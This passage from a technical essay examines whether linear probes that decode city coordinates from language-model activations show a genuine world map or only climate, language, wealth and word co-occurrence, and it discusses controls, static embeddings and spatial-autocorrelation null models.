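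A hypothetical model's activation for a city contains only three things: the city's average temperature, the family of its main local language, and whether its country's income is above $30,000 a head. We fit an ordinary linear regression to predict location from these, using ten cities in five parts of the Old World: London and Rome, Delhi and Dhaka, Cairo and Baghdad, Beijing and Guangzhou, and Lagos and Kinshasa. The regression places a city about 1.6 degrees farther north for each degree Celsius colder it is. Language family separates Cairo from Beijing, but separating London from Delhi takes income, since English and Hindi are both Indo-European. The table gives the predictions for seven other cities, using rounded temperatures.

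| City | Temperature | Language family | Rich country | True position | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 13 °C | Indo-European | yes | 49° N, 2° E | 48° N, 6° E |
| Shanghai | 17 °C | Sino-Tibetan | no | 31° N, 121° E | 32° N, 115° E |
| Kolkata | 27 °C | Indo-European | no | 23° N, 88° E | 24° N, 84° E |
| Khartoum | 30 °C | Afro-Asiatic | no | 16° N, 33° E | 19° N, 40° E |
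| Accra | 27 °C | Niger-Congo | no | 6° N, 0° | 1° S, 10° E |
| Addis Ababa | 16 °C | Afro-Asiatic | no | 9° N, 39° E | 42° N, 36° E |
| Cayenne | 27 °C | Indo-European | yes | 5° N, 52° W | 25° N, 9° E |

For the first five cities, $R^2$ is 0.95 for latitude and 0.98 for longitude, higher than the Llama-2-7B probe's 0.88 on the world set. The comparison favors the five-city regression, because these cities are typical of their regions. A random sample would include many exceptions, and temperature would not distinguish the southern hemisphere from the northern, since Sydney is about as warm as Casablanca. Still, the example needs no map, because each attribute varies smoothly or in patches over the Earth, and the regression finds a weighted sum of the attributes that approximates latitude or longitude.

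The errors for the last two cities show that the regression infers location from temperature, language and wealth. Addis Ababa is cool because it is more than 2,000 metres above sea level, so the regression places it in the Black Sea, about 3,700 km too far north. Cayenne is the capital of French Guiana, an overseas part of France on the coast of South America. Its language and wealth are associated with Europe and its heat with the tropics, so the regression places it in the Sahara, about 6,900 km away.

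Real activations contain far more than three attributes, and they plausibly include these three. Barenholtz notes that places in the same region tend to share vocabulary about language, culture and weather. He also cites earlier studies in which static embeddings predicted the GDP of countries and cities.

Shuffling the labels among the cities is a common control, but it cannot detect this kind of map. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) probed 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Held-out $R^2$ for coordinates was between about 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and near zero with shuffled labels. The paper calls this result a consistent linear world map and argues that none of the measurement artifacts it found in three other tasks can affect the result. Shuffling rules out a probe that merely fits noise. But it also breaks the link between a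 city's label and its temperature, so the $R^2$ of the three-attribute model above would fall to zero, just as a real map's would.

### Adjusting for attributes without erasing the map

One remedy from epidemiology is to measure the likely attributes and adjust for them. The analyst residualises the activations as for name frequency, this time using temperature, rainfall, language family, wealth and so on, and also subtracts from the coordinates whatever these attributes predict. The analyst then trains a new probe to predict the remaining coordinates, $Y^*$, from the remaining activations, $A^*$. The remaining latitude of Addis Ababa is strongly negative, because the city lies far south of the latitude its attributes predict. If the model represents only those attributes, nothing is left in $A^*$ and the probe scores zero. With a model that has a map, the probe should still predict that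 Addis Ababa is further south than its climate suggests.

We must adjust both the activations and the coordinates for the attributes. Suppose the attributes predict 95% of the variance in latitude, and a model encodes every latitude perfectly. If we adjust only the activations and score the new probe against the original latitudes, $R^2$ falls from 1 to 0.05, and the model wrongly appears to encode little beyond the attributes. If we score the same probe against the part of latitude that the attributes don't predict, $R^2$ is 1.

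Random error lowers this correlation, just as it lowers the one within countries, so less accurate maps are harder to recognise. A real but noisy map with an $R^2$ of 0.88 would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{5/17}$, or 0.54, and a researcher who expects a value near 1 would wrongly reject it.

Each further attribute leaves less of the latitude to predict. The length of the day on 21 June determines latitude everywhere between the two polar circles, and the time zone narrows longitude to a strip. An analyst who adjusts flexibly for both because they correlate with location removes location itself. $Y^*$ is then close to zero for every place, so a model with a perfect map gets the same result as one with no map. The list of attributes should therefore be short and fixed in advance, and each attribute should be one that distant places can share. Even then, the result rules out only the attributes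 on the list, as the analyst measured them.

Comparing nearby places also works for probes, subject to Paciorek's condition about scale. Climate and language often change little over 50 km, so a probe that correctly arranges towns within such a small area is probably not relying on them. But published probes are usually much too inaccurate to do this. Whole countries are a poor substitute because climate and wealth can vary within them. Northern Italy, for instance, is cooler and richer than the south. The ordering that Barenholtz recovered within countries, with correlations of about 0.5 after removing country identity, could therefore still follow these differences.

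The methods built around a smooth surface do not carry over to these probes. If latitude is the outcome, a flexible enough surface $g(s)$ can reproduce it exactly and leave nothing for the activations to explain. Restricted spatial regression would attribute to the activations everything they can predict, which gives the same result as the original probe. Spatial+ would remove every smooth function of location from the activations, including a map. It requires the exposure, here the activations, to vary locally for reasons other than location, but an activation that encodes only position has no such variation.

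### Places whose attributes disagree with their position

A sharper test uses places such as Addis Ababa and Cayenne, whose attributes suggest a different part of the world from the one they are in. Barenholtz recommends such tests, using items whose location differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest, but leaves them to future work.

Any probe may do badly on Cayenne simply because it is less well known than Paris, and a regression with limited information pulls southern places north whatever their climate, so the size of the error on these places is not enough. The direction is more informative, especially for two nearby places that differ in one attribute. Quito, high in the Andes, has an average temperature of about 15 °C, and Guayaquil, on the coast of Ecuador, about 26 °C. With the weights from the ten-city example, that difference alone would put Quito 18 degrees of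 latitude north of Guayaquil, when the true figure is 2 degrees. Both cities are in Ecuador and speak Spanish, so neither country nor language can produce the gap, and any general pull to the north should affect both about equally.

| Places | If the probe relies on the attribute | If it relies on position |
|---|---|---|
| Quito and Guayaquil | temperature puts Quito far to the north | Quito slightly to the north |
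| Budapest and Vienna | Hungarian, a relative of Finnish, pulls Budapest towards Finland | the two close together |
| Singapore and Batam, Indonesia | wealth pulls Singapore towards richer regions | almost the same point |
| Cayenne and Paramaribo, Suriname | French rule pulls Cayenne towards France | neighbours on the same coast |
| Iowa's Dallas County and the counties around it | the name pulls Dallas County towards Texas | no shift to the south |

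Many such pairs can be combined into one number. Write $y_i$ for the true position of a place, $p_i$ for the position that its attributes alone would suggest, and $\hat y_i$ for the probe's prediction. The lean towards the attributes is

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)\cdot(p_i-y_i)}{\sum_i\|p_i-y_i\|^2}$$

The lean $\lambda$ is 1 if the probe puts every place at the location its attributes suggest, and about 0 if its errors are unrelated to those attributes. If a probe put Addis Ababa at 14° N, the lean in latitude for that city would be 5/33, or 0.15. Neither the test places nor the cities used to calculate $p_i$ can be in the probe's training set. Comparing $\lambda$ with its value for ordinary places of similar latitude and fame would remove most of the effect of the general pull towards the average.

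A value near zero would be strong evidence against the attributes in question as an explanation. It would not show that the model has a map, because a model with a separate feature for each country could place Addis Ababa correctly using only its feature for Ethiopia. Pairs within one country, such as Quito and Guayaquil, cannot rule out such a model, since it would give both cities the same position and would also show no lean towards temperature. Ruling it out would also require the probe to put the places within each country in the right order.

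A large $\lambda$ would be harder to interpret. Suppose the activations contain both a blurred position and a precise temperature. Ridge regression will use both, because temperature improves its predictions for most cities, and it will then misplace Quito even though the model encodes roughly where Quito is. Researchers could check this by training a second probe on a sample that gives extra weight to cool highlands near the equator and the warmest places at higher latitudes, so that temperature is uncorrelated with latitude and no longer helps the probe predict it. If the second probe still locates unseen cities, the activations contain information about position that the first probe had mixed with climate.

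Prompts about places that share a name have to include a state or country to identify the place, and the probe can then rely on that word. Comparing Dallas County, Iowa, with other Iowa counties avoids this problem because every prompt contains the same state, so a shift towards Texas could only come from the word "Dallas".

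## How much of the map comes from word co-occurrence

"Dallas" mostly occurs in text near words about Texas, so a probe could place Dallas County, Iowa, too far south. A language model can learn this kind of association from word co-occurrence alone. To find out how much of the map such associations can produce, researchers fit the same probes to static embeddings, which contain only co-occurrence information.

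### Turning counts into vectors

A static embedding is one fixed vector per word. To make one, a program goes through a large body of text and counts how often each pair of words occurs within, say, 16 words of each other. Write $P_{ij}$ for the share of all such pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ for the overall frequency of word $i$. Karkada and colleagues compare the count with what chance would produce:

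$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

$M_{ij}$ is 0 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 if they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never do. The method then fits a vector $w_i$ for each word, usually with a few hundred numbers, so that $w_i\cdot w_j$ comes close to $M_{ij}$ for every pair. The vectors are too small to reproduce a table with hundreds of millions of entries, so they keep only its strongest patterns. Two towns that never appear in the same passage can still get similar vectors if both appear near the same other words.

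The best-known collections of static word vectors are GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. In all three, "Lincoln" has the same vector whether it means the president, the city in Nebraska or the city in England. A name with several words gets the average of its words' vectors. If a probe can read location from these vectors, the location was available from counts of neighbouring words. A language model's activations are evidence of something more only if a probe can read location from them more accurately. Barenholtz treats the static score as a lower bound on what word associations can do, since a method that used context could capture more of them.

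### Maps from newspapers

The idea that word co-occurrence carries geographic information is older than language models. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) computed vectors for 50 large US cities from samples of three to five million words from each of three American newspapers. They compared the vectors of every pair of cities, then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that similar pairs lie close together. Unlike training a probe, this procedure uses no coordinates. One axis of the map correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44.

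Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so shared state names could have produced this result. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other. The resulting coordinates correlated with the true ones at 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude. These maps are crude compared with the one 28 students in Memphis produced by marking the same cities on a nearly blank sheet. The averages of their marks correlated with the true coordinates at more than 0.8.

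Multidimensional scaling can't determine which way is north, because flipping the map leaves all the distances unchanged. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, solved this by using the direction words. They scored each of 25 European capitals by how much more similar its fastText vector was to "North" than to "South", and did the same for "East" and "West". Across eight languages, real latitude explained 24% of the variance in the first score and real longitude 10% of the variance in the second. Probes achieve far more than this, but these scores were computed without fitting anything to a map.

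*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared static vectors with language models by fitting probes to Word2Vec, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for 3,527 cities. It then measured how much lower each probe's error was than that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, the error was 56% lower for the larger BERT model and 50% lower for Word2Vec. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, 67% against 59%. The probes missed by 2,500 to 5,000 km on average, so they could place a city on roughly the right continent but not much more precisely.

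Word2Vec had an advantage in that comparison because it was trained on about 100 billion words of news, while BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Barenholtz says that Gurnee and Tegmark criticised the study for covering only a few hundred cities and using small models. The study covered thousands of cities, but its models were small. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static embeddings on the places in their own dataset.

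### The same places without a language model

Barenholtz ran that missing test on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places. Averaged word vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText, against the published 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. Between 85% and 92% of the place names contained at least one word with a vector.

This is weaker evidence for the role of co-occurrence than it seems, because Garg's letter counts reached 0.61 on nearly the same places. Garg's predictors had the advantage of being nonlinear, but averaged word vectors evidently contain little more information about a place's location than the spelling of its name does.

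Entity vectors make a better test. Wikipedia2Vec gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, trained to predict which words appear around links to that article and which other articles it is linked with. The English Lincoln therefore has a separate vector from Lincoln, Nebraska, and the spelling of the name doesn't directly affect either one. Barenholtz compared all the methods on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. Paired figures are for latitude and longitude.

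| What the probe receives | $R^2$ | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
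| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Identifying which place a name refers to raises the Wikipedia2Vec score from the low 0.60s to 0.79, level with Pythia's. Llama-2-7B still scores 0.11 higher, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.24 for the difference.

The entity vectors match Pythia only on $R^2$. Pythia's activations locate most places much more precisely, with half the median error. The $R^2$ values can still be equal because $R^2$ squares the errors, so a few very large ones count heavily. For example, a probe that missed nine places in ten by 1,190 km and the tenth by 6,900 km would have the same mean squared error as one that missed every place by 2,450 km. Pythia probably makes more very large errors because its input is a name such as Lincoln, which several places share, while each entity vector belongs to a single place.

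Barenholtz points out that the entity vectors also have the advantages of coming from Wikipedia, which is the source of the place list, and of being given each place's identity, which a language model must infer. Articles about towns also tend to link to their province and to neighbouring towns, so the links contain a good deal of geographic information. Barenholtz therefore calls the result an existence proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance, and does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. A closer comparison would train entity vectors on the same text as the language model, which is possible for Pythia because its training text is public.

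Most of Llama's advantage over averaged word vectors must come from the layers that process a name's tokens in context, not simply from combining the tokens. The average of Llama's input vectors for those tokens scores only about as well as static embeddings do.

### Which words point east

To see what a probe could be using, Barenholtz measured how similar the GloVe vectors of 15,923 common words were to the vector of every place name, then correlated each word's similarities with longitude and latitude across 33,500 places.

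Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred". Western places were closer to names of American universities and cities, such as "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". The words at the southern end were "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue". The words at the northern end, including "theorem" and "xerox", were a mixture that Barenholtz does not try to interpret.

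The strongest correlation was 0.45, so no single word accounts for more than about a fifth of the variance, and these correlations were the most extreme found in a very large search. Still, they show how a regression can predict longitude by combining words that have nothing to do with it. British spelling predicts a more easterly location because Britain, India and Australia all lie east of the United States. That prediction would be wrong for Jamaica and Guyana, which also use British spelling.

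Barenholtz also refitted the probe after deleting the directions that groups of words span in the GloVe vectors. Removing country names lowered $R^2$ for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for similar random words. Removing climate words lowered it by 0.019, compared with 0.008 for random words, and had no effect on longitude beyond chance. Removing economic terms had no more effect than removing random words on either coordinate. In static vectors at least, country associations seem to matter much more than temperature or wealth. But each removal took out at most 20 of 300 dimensions and left most of the signal, so a climate signal could well remain elsewhere in the vectors.

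### Subtracting the word vectors

To test how much of the location information in Llama's activations is also in the static vectors, Barenholtz removed from each activation whatever the averaged word vector for the same name could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The subtraction removed at most a third of the variance in the activations, yet $R^2$ fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the coordinate and the static embeddings. For Pythia, $R^2$ fell from just under 0.8 to between 0.20 and 0.29.

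Two controls show that the drop depends on the information in the word vectors. Removing the same share of variance along random directions hardly changed the scores. Subtracting predictions based on word vectors assigned to the wrong places also had little effect.

This sounds like strong evidence that the map is mostly word associations, but a real map would produce nearly the same drop. Suppose the activations encode true latitude plus random error, with the error's variance equal to $v$ times that of latitude, and the word vectors predict a share $s$ of the variance in latitude. The subtraction then removes that share of latitude from the activations. The new probe, scored against full latitude, reaches

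$$R^2=\frac{(1-s)^2}{(1-s)+v}$$

An original score of 0.88 implies a $v$ of 0.136. If $s$ is 0.55, which is typical of the averaged word vectors, the new score is 0.35, in the middle of the range Barenholtz found for Llama. The drop mainly reflects how well word vectors predict location, so it can't show whether the activations hold a map or a set of associations.

A more informative comparison starts from the activations with country identity removed. A new probe trained on these had within-country correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing the static vectors' remaining contribution lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance instead lowered them only to 0.54 and 0.52. Static vectors therefore share some of Llama's ordering of places within countries, but about 70% of the variance that the probe explained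 for latitude, and just over half for longitude, does not depend on them.

What remains after the subtraction could still consist of associations, because the subtraction used vectors for the words in a name, and those vectors combine all the places and people that share the words. No published study appears to have repeated the subtraction with entity vectors, which would also remove the associations specific to each town.

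### From distance to waves

None of this explains why counts of neighbouring words should contain a map at all. Karkada and colleagues derive one from a single assumption, which they call translation symmetry. For a group of words such as place names, they assume that

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,C(d_{ij})$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two places and $C$ is some function of distance. Two towns 100 km apart in Normandy then occur together as often, relative to how common their names are, as two towns 100 km apart in Kansas.

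They first consider evenly spaced places on a map whose edges wrap round, so leaving on the right means returning on the left. They prove that the principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which the vectors differ most, are sine and cosine waves across this map. The function $C$ determines each wave's strength. If co-occurrence fades smoothly with distance, the longest waves are usually the strongest.

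A straight road with many evenly spaced towns illustrates how waves can encode position. In this example, $M$ shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) over every 35% of the road's length, and position $x$ runs from −1 at one end to 1 at the other. The formulas that Karkada and colleagues derive for a line with two ends give a first component proportional to $\sin(2.16x)$, which rises along most of the road and bends back slightly near each end. A regression on this component alone predicts the towns' positions with an $R^2$ of 0.94. The second component is symmetrical about the middle of the road, so it can't distinguish the two halves and doesn't improve the prediction. The third has a shorter wavelength, and including it raises $R^2$ to 0.99.

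For the map that wraps round, Karkada and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of the best linear probe that uses only the $r$ strongest components. In two dimensions it is

$$1-R^2\;\le\;\frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{r}{\pi}}-\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\right)^{-1}$$

With 100 components, $R^2$ must be at least 0.88, and with 400, at least 0.94. The first figure equals Llama-2-7B's score by coincidence. The proof assumes a very large number of places, noise-free statistics, and slow waves that are stronger than fast ones.

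This weakens one of Gurnee and Tegmark's arguments. They found that a probe restricted to the main directions of the activations gets much of the ordering right, and they took this as a sign of a map. Under the theory, a probe on plain word vectors would do the same.

### Testing the theory on US states

Real places are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the waves numerically for the 48 contiguous US states. They assumed that $M$ shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 20 degrees. They picked this value by eye, but report that the predicted patterns hardly depend on it. They then compared the predicted components with those of word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, of a text-embedding model, and of activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model.

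The strongest components vary slowly across the country in all three, for example from one coast to the other. But the comparison relies on how similar the maps look, and it covers only 48 places. For Gemma, they left out the strongest component because it mainly separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest. The prompts also contained the word "location". They measured how co-occurrence depends on distance in time for months and years, but did not show the same measurement for distance between states.

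The assumption that co-occurrence depends on distance is most likely to fail at national borders. Lille is much closer to Brussels than to Lyon, but texts about France may well mention Lille and Lyon together more often. If co-occurrence depended only on whether two places share a country, every component would be constant within each country and change only at borders, so the embeddings would encode which country a place is in but not where it is within that country. Liétard and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 between Word2Vec vectors for cities in the same country and 0.24 for cities in different countries. Dependence on either distance or shared country could produce this gap. Comparing pairs of towns the same distance apart, some with a border between them and some without, would show how much each contributes.

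### Deleting the direct evidence

If the map comes from place names that occur together, deleting those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tried this with the months of the year, which form a circle in embeddings because December is next to January. They set the count for every pair of months to the chance level, as if text never linked one month to another, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", whose vector also reflects the verb.)

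The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word $i$ a favourite time of year $t_i$, so that its frequency at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr)$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and falls away on either side. Averaged over the year, the rate at which two words occur together then depends only on the gap between their favourite times. With thousands of seasonal words, the resulting pattern is so strong that changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects it. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

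They expect geography to work the same way, with words for crops, foods and rivers in the role of "ski", but they did not run the deletion on place names.

An earlier experiment by Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, seems to contradict them. They invented maps with 20 cities and wrote artificial texts about them, using only statements such as "A is north of B" or "A is near B". In one version, statements about nearby cities were more frequent. In the other, every pair of cities appeared equally often. Four standard static methods, tried on three maps with two kinds of statement, recovered the map in 23 of 24 cases from the first version and in 2 of 24 from the second. Avery and colleagues concluded that these methods need nearby cities to occur together more often.

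The two results are compatible because, apart from place names, the artificial texts contained no words whose frequency varied with location. In real text, a town's name occurs near thousands of such words. Static embeddings need some word frequency that varies with location, but it doesn't have to be how often place names occur together.

### Chords and constellations

Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026). If co-occurrence stays the same under some set of transformations, such as rotations of a sphere, that set determines the shapes the embeddings can take. The researchers confirmed the circle of months and found that the chords in 371 Bach chorales form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory.

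Their third case is the closest to geography. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when asked which ones are close together in the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts that the strongest components form the sphere and that weaker ones form shorter waves across it, called spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues found these components in the expected order in five of seven models.

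Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in text. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, they found no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky, probably because most of the names have other uses. They did find one in four books totaling about 131,000 words, and embeddings made from those books gave a rough sphere. This result is less surprising because they chose the four from 24 astronomy books for having co-occurrence counts that correlated with position.

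They did not test places on Earth, but the theory suggests that the three strongest components on a globe would give each place's position in three-dimensional space. If places were scattered evenly over the surface, a linear probe on those three numbers would reach an $R^2$ of 0.99 for latitude but only 0.56 for longitude, because longitude is circular. Using three-dimensional positions as the probe's targets would remove this problem.

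### Waves in genes

Earlier researchers saw similar gradients and waves in the principal components of human genetic data and read them as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that these patterns also arise when genetic similarity simply declines with distance. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for removing them before interpreting the map.

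The mathematics of principal components in genetics is closely related to the theory of word embeddings. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, showed that a genome's position on the principal components follows from the average time since each pair of genomes shared an ancestor. In the theory of word embeddings, the table $M$ takes the place of these average times. In both cases, pairwise similarity that falls with distance is enough to produce the waves.

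In *Genomic landscape and fine-scale population structure of Helicobacter pylori across China* (2026), the first principal component of the genomes of a stomach bacterium tracks longitude with an $R^2$ of 0.44, and the second tracks latitude with an $R^2$ of 0.45. One can decode location from these genomes, but nobody would say that the bacteria have a model of China.

The comparison also limits what Karkada and colleagues can conclude from the slow waves in Gemma's activations. The waves show that neighbouring states have similar activations, but a model that had worked out the states' positions from written descriptions would have the same waves, so they don't establish that word co-occurrence is the reason.

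### What a map made from text means

Researchers who agree that text contains a map disagree about what this implies. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn superficial statistics or representations that reflect the real world. Barenholtz counts static embeddings among the superficial statistics and concludes that researchers can't use a probe's accuracy to distinguish the two. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* presents its results as further evidence of grounded representations. Gatti and colleagues used a very similar method but conclude that maps can arise without any spatial computation. Karkada and colleagues trace the geometry to word statistics but describe it as a form of perceptual grounding.

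"Superficial statistics" can also end up "reflecting the real world", because nearby towns occur together in text when they share roads, rivers, employers and football leagues. The mileage table in a road atlas gives only a number for each pair of towns, but that is enough to reconstruct a map. Louwerse and Zwaan did roughly the same with word co-occurrence in newspapers.

Co-occurrence is therefore a mediator, a step on the path by which location affects the activations. Location shapes what people write, which in turn shapes the model. Poverty in the pollution example was instead a confounder, a rival cause of bad health. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect being measured, so subtracting static vectors from activations can't show that the activations lack real geography.

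Word co-occurrence can explain much of a probe's accuracy, so decoding coordinates does not show that a model has built something beyond the statistics of its text. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, a world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. If the input includes word statistics, an $R^2$ of 0.79 from entity vectors means that most of the published score does not meet this condition. Word statistics also reflect more than location. For example, British spelling is common in former British colonies, so a probe that uses it will place Jamaica too far east.

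Llama's median error is 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the static vectors, and its ordering within countries is better. The cause of this difference is still in dispute. Llama may have learned richer associations, or it may combine statements about where places are. The artificial texts of Avery and colleagues suggest a way to separate these explanations. In the balanced version, co-occurrence doesn't indicate distance, but the statements still describe the map. Avery and colleagues recovered it with a model that stores every statement and combines them when queried. If a language model trained on such text also developed decodable coordinates, it must have derived the layout from the content of the statements rather than from co-occurrence between cities.

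## Null models and held-out regions

Suppose a probe recovered the coordinates of the cities in Avery and colleagues' artificial texts with a correlation of 0.5. To judge that score, researchers need to know what a model without a map would score. They estimate this with a null model, which generates data without the effect in question. The usual null for coordinate probes shuffles the coordinates among the places. This null is easy to beat, because shuffling also destroys the smoothness that makes unrelated maps resemble one another.

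### Unrelated maps that match

Take 1,000 evenly spaced points along a straight line, which geographers call a transect, and measure two unrelated quantities at each. If neighbouring values are alike, the points partly repeat one another. The effective sample size is the number of independent points that would estimate the correlation between the two quantities equally well. Write $\rho_x(k)$ for the correlation between values of the first quantity $k$ steps apart, and $\rho_y(k)$ for the same in the second. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* gives the general formula as

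$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)}$$

Often the correlations shrink by a constant factor with each step, $a$ for one quantity and $b$ for the other. The sum is then $(1+ab)/(1-ab)$, which gives the version that *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* uses:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, the 1,000 points are equivalent to about 105 independent points, and a correlation must reach 0.19 instead of 0.06 to be significant at the 5% level. If either quantity has no autocorrelation, the effective sample size remains 1,000, however smooth the other is.

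The loss is greater on a map, where each place has similar neighbours in every direction. Suppose adjacent points on a 32 by 32 grid have a correlation of 0.9, and each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.9. The 1,024 points then carry roughly as much information as 20 independent ones, and two unrelated quantities could easily have a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4. An ordinary p-value for a list of countries, such as the 0.06 that Godey and colleagues found for latitude and name frequency, is therefore probably too low.

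Economists ran into this problem in the many studies reporting that modern incomes or attitudes depend on events in the same places centuries ago, such as medieval pogroms or the slave trade. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested how easily such results arise by chance. He regressed one smooth random map on another, unrelated one, using their values at 200 random sites in a square. The t-statistic, the estimated slope divided by its standard error, conventionally counts as significant above 2. When the correlation between sites faded over 0.3 of the square's side, nearly half of the regressions exceeded that threshold. Keeping false positives to 5% would have required a threshold of 5.5, which with 200 sites means a correlation between the maps of 0.36 instead of 0.14. Of 27 published studies, only about a quarter were robust to noise of this kind.

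In a later paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) replaced each study's historical variable with random maps that matched its spatial structure. They also introduced a regression method that allows for broad trends and for similar errors at nearby places. With this method, 2 of 30 studies had an effect significant at the 5% level. They stress that the other effects may still be real, since the data are too weak to tell.

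More data does not necessarily prevent spurious correlations. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, studied random maps on which the difference between two places has a variance proportional to the distance between them, however far apart they are. Two independent maps of this kind, drawn for 722 commuting zones in the United States, correlated strongly. They prove that as the number of places and the area grow, the test statistic exceeds any fixed threshold with a probability approaching 1, even when researchers group the places into clusters and allow for similar errors within each one. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, provide software for detecting and correcting the problem.

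Müller and Watson also show that such a map will appear to depend on any smooth function of location. Latitude is one such function, so a neuron whose values drift at random across the globe could have a highly "significant" correlation with latitude. Significance matters more for single neurons and small differences between models than for the main probe result, whose $R^2$ of 0.88 on thousands of unseen places is far too high to be an accident of sampling. Barenholtz calculated confidence intervals for differences between models by resampling whole countries. This accounts for similarity within a country but not between neighbouring countries, so the intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

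### Random maps with the right smoothness

A better null than shuffling is a surrogate map, which keeps the autocorrelation of the original map and randomises everything else. Neuroscientists often use surrogate maps because many properties of the brain vary smoothly across its surface. They have three common methods for making these maps.

- A spin test projects the brain's surface onto a sphere and rotates one map by a random angle relative to the other, as *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* describes. Every value keeps its neighbours but lands somewhere new.
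- Variogram matching shuffles the values, then smooths and rescales them until similarity fades with distance as it did in the original.
- Moran spectral randomisation builds surrogates from the spatial weights matrix, the table that says which places are neighbours. *Neuronal timescales are functionally dynamic and shaped by cortical microarchitecture* bases the weights on distance along the brain's surface.

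The last method has a simple explanation. After centring, a symmetric weights matrix has a set of eigenvectors $v_k$, which are wave-like maps that range from broad gradients to patterns that change from one place to the next. Any map, measured from its mean, is a weighted sum of these, $z=\sum_k c_k v_k$, and its Moran's I is

$$I=\frac{n}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k c_k^2}{\sum_k c_k^2}$$

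where $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue of $v_k$. Only the squares of the coefficients $c_k$ appear. Flipping their signs at random therefore gives a new map with exactly the same Moran's I, but with its peaks and hollows in other places.

*Neuronal timescales are functionally dynamic and shaped by cortical microarchitecture* found that all three methods gave similar results. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* prefers spin tests where possible because they tend to be more conservative. *BrainSpace*, a software toolbox, recommends spin tests when the data cover most of a sphere and Moran spectral randomisation otherwise. Randomly rotating the locations of towns around the globe would put most of them in the sea, so Moran spectral randomisation would suit them better.

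Researchers could test a neuron by comparing its correlation with latitude to its correlations with a thousand surrogates of latitude. They could test a whole probe by training it to predict the surrogates instead of the real coordinates. If it predicts them about as well as it predicts latitude, the activations vary smoothly over the Earth in many ways, and latitude is not special among them. This would be evidence against dedicated axes for latitude and longitude in the model, but not against every kind of map. A mesh of reference points, which Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the model has, could fit any smooth surface.

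### What the probe learns by itself

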